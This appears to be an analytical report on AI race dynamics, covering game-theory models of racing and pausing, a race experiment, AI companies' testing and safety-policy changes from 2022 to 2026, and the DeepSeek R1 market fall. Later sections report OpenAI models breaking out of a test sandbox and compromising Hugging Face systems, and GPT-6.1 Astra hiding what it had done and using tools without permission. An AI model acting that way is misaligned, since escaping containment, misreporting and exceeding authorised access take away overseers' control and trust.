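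In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubted that real research is so predictable, and they let luck play a part. In their version, for two states,

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

They call the number *m* decisiveness. A state with a lead in score of 0.4 wins about 60% of the time if *m* is 1 and about 92% if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one, in which the leader always wins.

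Decisiveness is low when a technology depends on finding the right idea among many, because a weaker team may get lucky, and high when the technology is a new version of something that already exists. A race between AI companies that mostly scale up known designs would therefore be more decisive than one between companies still looking for a new method. But no one has measured decisiveness for AI, and it could change if the known designs stop improving.

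When states know nobody's capability, or only their own, the risk of disaster in the model always rises with decisiveness, unless it is already zero. States have little reason to give up safety for a little extra speed if it hardly changes who wins. The same holds at the extremes when everyone's capability is public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revised the information-hazard result. In their model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the follower is unlikely to win, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Which effect is larger, averaged over all possible races, depends on decisiveness (*m*). In their main worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous when *m* is lower. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

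This is more encouraging than the 2013 paper for analysts who publish estimates of a rival's position, but it does not support openness in every case. An accurate estimate may calm a race if it puts the rival six months behind, but intensify it if the gap is six weeks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical races. After Sputnik showed publicly that the superpowers were close, Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite project. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got. Argentina and Brazil, whose distance from the nuclear powers was publicly known, chose not to race.

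The fullest example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Funding and secrecy increased, and the first test went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues still had some fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

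These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations and each has other explanations. The United States entered the war between 1940 and 1942, which raised enmity while the physics was becoming clearer. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear technology in return. Teller's team calculated the risk to the atmosphere before the test and found it improbable, so they did not simply abandon safety for speed.

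The authors also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser tests or deploys dangerous technology too, each state is harmed by the other's carelessness and gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so both take fewer precautions. This version seems closer to AI, where companies that are behind also release models.

### When stopping is in a country's interest

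In these models, teams choose how careful to be while they race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked whether a self-interested country would ever stop. They considered two countries that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically important work. Each country either pauses or races. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers.

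The important change in Roussel and colleagues' model is that the harm from a disaster, *C*, can take any value, measured against a safe victory worth 1. In the 2013 model, a disaster could never be worse than victory by the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues' model also includes the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether the technology can be built at all.

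Take two equally capable countries, a winner who gains everything and little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale). The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Cost of disaster, *C* | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

In the middle case, called "Trust", each country would rather pause if the other pauses, but neither wants to pause alone. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, and so does reducing the winner's advantage by 30%.

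The size of the gap matters here too. If *C* is 1.5, two countries that are level both race. If one leads by 0.2, it does better to pause even when the other races, because it will probably win anyway. A leader who mistakenly believed the two were level would race without needing to. But this result is awkward for advocates of a pause, because the follower does best to keep racing and has about a 38% chance of winning. The paper calls this case "Subversion".

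The model shows that stopping can be rational for a selfish country, but not that any country is now in that position. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, but argue that it is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and safety summits since 2023. Those are signs of concern, but they don't show whether a government thinks disaster would be 1.5 times or nine times as bad as victory would be good. Both countries in the model know the size of the gap and choose only once, and the paper leaves aside how either could check that the other had paused. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

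Others had reached similar conclusions without these thresholds. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), point out that the assumptions that make a race look necessary also make it dangerous. If superintelligence brings overwhelming military power, a rival has good reason to attack before the system is finished. If its power comes from very rapid improvement, its makers are more likely to lose control of it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense for a country that is certain its opponent will race, but argue that nobody can be certain of this and that a country's own behaviour affects its opponent's.

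### Can talk of a race create one?

When two countries are in the Trust case, the outcome depends on what each believes about the other. If American officials keep hearing that China is racing, racing becomes their best choice. Chinese officials see them race and come to the same conclusion. The claim that China is racing is then true, although both sides would have preferred to pause. This happens only in the Trust case. If the harm from a disaster seems small enough, both countries race whatever anyone says.

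In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. The possible harms they listed included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation, but recognised that the race story partly reflected real changes, such as China's national goals and companies' competition for scarce researchers.

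Later writers tied the idea of an AI race more closely to safety risks. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that a race makes technical precautions less likely even if the race is only a story. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that countries should worry less about falling behind than about the belief in a race, which could make them rush to deploy unsafe systems. In a review of writing on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics who said the phrase exaggerated China's abilities and fed a self-reinforcing military build-up.

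Khrushchev's missile boasts helped produce an arms race. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. But he never backed up the claim with evidence, and the Americans responded by building faster. By 1965 they had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives and investors promoted the idea of an AI race in Washington through advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, used the idea in an essay against AI safety regulation. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people at most mental work.

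Whether China is running the same race is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. As evidence on the other side, the American Enterprise Institute has pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence in late 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. The roadmap makes it harder to treat the race as purely an American invention, although one company's plan is not national policy.

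### An experiment with 338 players

The models calculate what perfectly rational players would do, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simulated race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 participants, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

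Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose "Safe", which moved them one step forward, or "Unsafe", which moved them one and a half steps and immediately earned them more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

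Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. In a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, each player earns 59 points if both always choose Safe. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even in the 90% group. But if both always choose Unsafe in that group, each can expect only about 7. In the 10% group, two players who always choose Unsafe earn about 61 points each, slightly more than if they always chose Safe, so choosing Unsafe there was hardly reckless.

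Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players facing a 90% maximum to be more careful than players facing 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, in 56.4% and 55.8% of decisions. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it didn't.

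The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two groups. So people responded to a very low risk, though raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference.

After the data did not support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han searched for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient for an opponent's Unsafe move was 0.61 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move in return by about 1.8. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either move would then choose Unsafe about 65% of the time.

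Even this pattern depends on the method. The preregistered regression, which allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, gave a coefficient of only 0.28 and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), so part of the larger figure may reflect differences between reckless and careful pairs. The researchers warn against reading it as the effect of one move on the next, because each move depends on everything both players did before.

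The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). The analyses differ only in whether they account for the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Together, the measured factors explained little of what people did from round to round.

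To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. Successful strategies spread by imitation. When selection was strong, always Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%, copying after an Unsafe start at 60%, and copying after a Safe start at 90%. The simulation shows how copying could sustain unsafe behaviour among people who are not especially drawn to risk. But the researchers built it after seeing the data, and it matched the real choices best when imitation was very noisy.

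Role-playing games offer less rigorous evidence about those who fall behind. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2024) describes sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising. Careful safety work often came to nothing because a losing country started a war before its rival could finish. Players generally portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, and AI companies as less responsible than either. Those portrayals are evidence of the players' beliefs, which may be quite different from how countries and companies behave.

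The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment always had a rival, so the results cannot separate the effect of competition on their risk-taking from the effect of the higher rewards for Unsafe moves. Players could also see exactly where their opponent stood, so they could not overestimate a rival's progress. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence on that mistake, which a surprise release might encourage.

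Real laboratories also differ from the experiment's players in other ways that matter for the race models. They race repeatedly, against several rivals, under laws and in front of customers who may leave after a serious failure. Their carelessness can harm people outside the company, while a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Safety work also doesn't always slow a company down, since a test that finds a fault can improve the product. A company whose safety work mostly helps in this way has less reason to cut testing when a rival catches up, so finding out whether companies have cut testing requires examining their own records.

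## How AI companies changed testing and safety rules under competition, 2022 to 2026

Most of those records are private, so outsiders rely on the companies' published rules and safety reports, and on accounts from employees, many of them anonymous. A rival's release could reduce safety investment by shortening tests, by drawing staff and computing power towards products, or by giving a company a reason to loosen its written rules. All three have been reported since late 2022. It is harder to show that the rival was the cause, because companies also hurry for conferences, investors and customers.

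### The ChatGPT shock

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after adapting an existing model in about two weeks. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. They had some grounds for worry, since Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, although it had chosen to keep it for safety research. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI's release had apparently weakened Anthropic's reason for waiting, although nobody has suggested that Anthropic dropped a test.

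Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not opened to the general public. In December 2022 its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a start-up because mistakes would damage its reputation, CNBC reported. About a week later, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and reassigned people, including some from its Trust and Safety department, to build AI products. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not issued a code red himself.

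In January the same newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. A "green lane" would speed up approval by the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics. This is good evidence that a rival's release loosened a company's rules, because the change followed within weeks and Google's own slides describe it. But Google's earlier caution had protected its reputation and search business as well as the public, so some of the caution it gave up may have had little to do with safety.

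Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a false answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. On 8 February, after Reuters pointed out the error, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake or to the impression that Microsoft was ahead. Google's managers could therefore have concluded either that they should check their products more carefully or that they should release them faster.

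Bard opened to the public in March. According to the New York Times, two Google employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against the release, and the director in charge of the reviews removed that recommendation from their document. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former employees and reported that some who tried Bard before its release had called it a liar and warned that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. Google replied that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

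The employees blamed the rush to catch up, and the timing supports their account. But reviewers and managers also disagree at companies without close rivals, and nobody has published a comparison with Google's earlier products.

In October 2022, Microsoft cut a team that worked on the ethics of its products to about seven people. ChatGPT cannot explain that decision, because it was released the following month. At a meeting after the cut, a vice-president told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, according to a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft was the challenger in search and saw a chance to take business from Google. It abolished the team in March 2023 during wider layoffs, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

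The Bing chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until March. Within days of the launch, the chatbot was sending threats and declarations of love to users in long conversations. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns on 17 February and acknowledged that very long sessions could confuse the model. More testing with long conversations would probably have revealed the fault. An internal email later published by the New York Times suggests why Microsoft did not wait. In it, an executive wrote that it would be a fatal error to worry about things that could be fixed later.

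### Less time for tests

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months, and critics usually judge its later testing against that standard. In May 2024 it presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week and sent invitations to the launch party before knowing the results. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google's conference, that safety staff worked 20-hour days, and that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness.

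OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. In the safety report it published that August, it rated the model's persuasiveness as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release. The company wrote in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers had used successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. This account and the employees' complaints can both be true, because the outsiders used unfinished versions, while the employees were complaining about the last formal tests before release.

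The Journal attributes the deadline to Google, but Google's conference had been scheduled for months and OpenAI had learned nothing new about Google's models. Race pressure, the incentive to accept more risk when a company believes a rival is close or ahead, may have played a part, and so may the simpler wish to get news coverage first.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the full amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI's products were also short of computing power, and their popularity would have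 caused that shortage even without a close rival.

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days to assess its most powerful models, down from months, citing eight people familiar with the tests. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which was due for release within days. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing times.

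OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In new safety rules that The Decoder covered a few days later, OpenAI justified faster tests on technical grounds, saying that new training methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. An automated test can run thousands of questions overnight, so fewer days need not mean less testing. But such a test is less likely to reveal a danger that nobody has thought to ask about, which is what the GPT-4 tester described.

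OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to The Information and the Wall Street Journal. He encouraged temporary transfers between teams and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it.

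Altman's memo responded directly to Google's progress, but the projects he delayed were commercial, and the reported disagreement was about the quality of GPT-5.2. Nothing in these reports shows that OpenAI moved people off safety work or shortened a safety test. A code red can be a strong reaction to a rival without reducing safety investment.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to develop and release. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two levels of dangerous ability in each area. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of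 dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development as well.

A section headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to change the safeguards it requires if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the change only if it

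- judges that overall risk would not meaningfully increase,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show it.

The reasoning is sound in some cases. If anyone can download a model that gives useful help with a weapon, a refusal by ChatGPT prevents less harm than it used to. OpenAI applied similar reasoning before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, then compared the result with o3 and with other companies' open models. They found it might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and OpenAI cited the comparison as one reason for going ahead with the release.

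Requiring rigorous confirmation also guards against overreaction. OpenAI would need evidence that a rival's model had reached a specific dangerous ability and had weaker safeguards, not just a high leaderboard rank or a week of alarmed headlines about a Chinese model.

The judgement about overall risk is the weak point. If five companies each weakened a safeguard, and each change added half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, every company could call its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would have added about two and a half points. The requirement to stay above the least careful company limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, since one reckless developer could still lead several others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

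OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this publicly, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's release had influenced a decision.

Critics focused on the clause itself, and Fortune (2025) reported objections from several, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it left the required level of assurance vague. The post also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. Others objected that the new version no longer covered persuasion, where GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded a limit the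 year before. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would deal with it.

Anthropic wrote such a condition before OpenAI did. In October 2024 it included a footnote in its rules that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It promised in that case to acknowledge the risk and press the American government for regulation. Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless other organisations adopted similar ones. That wording is looser than OpenAI's because Google doesn't have to confirm that a rival has built anything dangerous. Anthropic's footnote came before DeepSeek's R1, so the idea can't have been a reaction to that release.

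### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the company could not put adequate protections in place. Few companies had made such a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the original promise and the substantially different version that replaced it on 24 February 2026.

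The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is more demanding, and Anthropic no longer commits to following it on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives a reason that resembles the race models in the previous section. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models.

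Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up an unconditional promise because of what it expected rivals to do. That expectation may be correct, but it is harder to check than a claim about an existing model. If Anthropic has overestimated how reckless its competitors will be, it has weakened its rules unnecessarily.

The policy also contains promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. TIME reported that Anthropic would also delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. An exaggerated report of a rival's progress could therefore lead Anthropic not to delay, by persuading its leaders that it was no longer ahead.

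Competition was not the only reason for the change, since a company without competitors would also have faced ambiguous tests and the difficulty of securing model weights. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and RAND's judgment, in a report, that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

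In public, Anthropic gave competition more prominence. Semafor quoted an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, mentioned "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the matter but did not seem wrong. He added that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

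Anthropic did add requirements. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, sometimes with outside review. It also sets public safety goals and openly grades its progress toward them. These changes make it easier to see what the company is doing, but they don't replace the promise to pause, because Anthropic describes the goals as targets, not hard commitments.

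This is the best documented case so far of competition loosening a safety rule, because the company itself says that is what happened. Its explanation still calls for some caution, since a company that found its promise too expensive or difficult to keep would also find it convenient to blame its rivals.

### Stricter rules and delayed releases

Surprise releases have also led to more testing. Within a year of ChatGPT's launch, Britain had held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States had announced institutes to test advanced models, now called UK AISI and CAISI. The summit also prompted companies to publish safety policies. In its submission, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks, and it published the first version of its framework in December 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised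 to publish safety frameworks. Before a third, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported on how it had kept its earlier promises.

Some of this later became law in California, New York and the European Union, which now require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework can go beyond them. A company under pressure from a rival can quickly rewrite its voluntary rules, but not the legal ones.

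Companies have also added safeguards and delayed releases while rivals were close. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, as its policy then required. It later judged that it had been able to do this alone and at reasonable cost. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss indefinitely for more safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports Altman's explanation that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are out. The delay lasted less than a month. Moonshot had released a strong open model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the delay, so OpenAI might also have wanted time to improve its own.

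The largest pause came in August 2026, a few weeks after the release of Kimi K3. In July OpenAI models had broken out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the company tests them, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

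In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Automated monitors now watched for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, and staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitors used about a fifth as much computing power as the work they watched. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

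This is a substantial safety investment by a company with close rivals, but it doesn't show that the written rules were strict. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had so far determined only that Astra might be Critical. It paused much of the work on the model but continued the training and evaluations that met its strictest security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. Two days later the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came less than four weeks after the first announcement.

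Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered OpenAI's pause a good sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns.

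Competition for staff may have contributed to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other people responsible for safety or ethics had recently left. The race models do not include this competition, in which a company that neglects safety loses the people it needs to build its next model. Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts lasted.

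The departures can be read less favourably. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI broke up a safety team in the same summer that it spent heavily on monitoring. A reorganisation before a share sale could explain the breakup, and a serious security failure could explain the spending, so a rival need not have caused either.

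Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as an improvement on GPT-6 Astra in carrying out long tasks without help. Saachi Jain, by then its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised task and reporting honestly on its work, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's tests had also found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes hid what it had or hadn't done, and it used outside tools without permission, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

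OpenAI withdrew a nearly finished product because of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, even though it could have announced the product at its developer conference the next day. Competition therefore doesn't always determine what a company releases. But the withdrawal may have done OpenAI only modest commercial harm. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had new products. A model that doesn't follow its instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case would be stronger evidence of restraint if OpenAI had withheld a model that its customers would have liked and that only outsiders had reason to fear.

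OpenAI has since tightened its requirements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. By November, OpenAI was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Anthropic said the same month that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI, by contrast, had already cancelled a release.

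OpenAI still argues that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised a proposal by Altman and his colleagues that all developers should have to show that their safeguards work before their AI exceeds agreed levels of ability. They said OpenAI's earlier pause had hurt it competitively. The proposal did not set the first level or specify how a company would pass the check.

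### What would separate race pressure from ordinary haste

Nearly all accounts of shortened tests report how long testers had, and some report a motive, but few report how long testers would have had without the rival's release. To estimate that, a researcher would need each model's testing schedule from before the release and the date of every later change. If a company cut a planned test from 30 days to 20 the week after a rival's surprise release, the timing would suggest that the release prompted the cut. If the company had planned 20 days all along, the release could not have shortened the test.

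Testing times may also be falling for everyone. One remedy is to compare models that compete with the rival's product with others that don't:

effect of the release = cut in testing for competing models − cut in testing for other models

Suppose that, after a rival's release, testing time falls by ten days for competing models and by six days for other models, and that the six-day drop comes from better automation. The release then accounts for about four of the ten days, if testing time would otherwise have fallen equally for both groups. These numbers are invented. No company has published real ones, although *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the topics that company policies commonly cover.

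Besides the number of days spent on testing, the records should include the tests that the company planned and then dropped, the staff and computing power it assigned, the faults it knew about at launch, and the faults that appeared afterwards. If a company halves its testing time but users find no more serious problems than before, automation has probably made up the difference. Counting the problems that users find would miss rare disasters, which are the main reason for much of the testing.

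The kind of deadline also helps show why a company made cuts. Cuts that cluster before events scheduled months ahead, such as conferences, financial results and share sales, suggest ordinary commercial haste, while cuts that follow a competitor's unexpected model suggest race pressure. GPT-4o would fall mostly into the first group and Google's "green lane" into the second.

Outsiders may soon be able to collect some of this information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes arrangements for four organisations, including METR, to work inside the company and publish what they find. They could record how the test schedule changes when a rival's release surprises everyone, and again a few weeks later, once careful measurement has shown how far behind the rival is. A company that shortened its tests because it feared being overtaken should then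 restore them, while one that was simply in a hurry would have no reason to.

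## DeepSeek R1 and the market fall of January 2025

Rival companies changed their plans within weeks of the releases of ChatGPT and Gemini 3, but the American stock market seemed to react to DeepSeek, a Chinese company affiliated with a hedge fund, in a single day. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by close to $600 billion. Most commentators blamed R1, a model that DeepSeek had released a week earlier and apparently trained for very little money.

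### From V3 to the fall

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released in late December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put V3's training cost at $5.576 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called V3 the real innovation and wrote that people should have noticed it at the time.

R1 followed on 20 January. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview the previous September. R1 was roughly level with o1 in mathematics and science, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. It also published the weights and let people use R1 in a free app.

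American markets were closed for a holiday on 20 January, and the rest of that week passed without a crash. By the following Monday, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's free app chart in several countries, including the United States (MacRumors, *Budget AI Model DeepSeek Overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*, 2025). In *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek*, Aspan (2025) wrote that China might be about to burst Silicon Valley's AI bubble.

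The losses fell mainly on companies that make chips. Taboga found that between Friday's close and Monday's, an index of semiconductor companies lost 9.1%, while the Nasdaq 100 lost 3.0% and the S&P 500 lost 1.5%. Amazon and Meta, which buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers, rose slightly.

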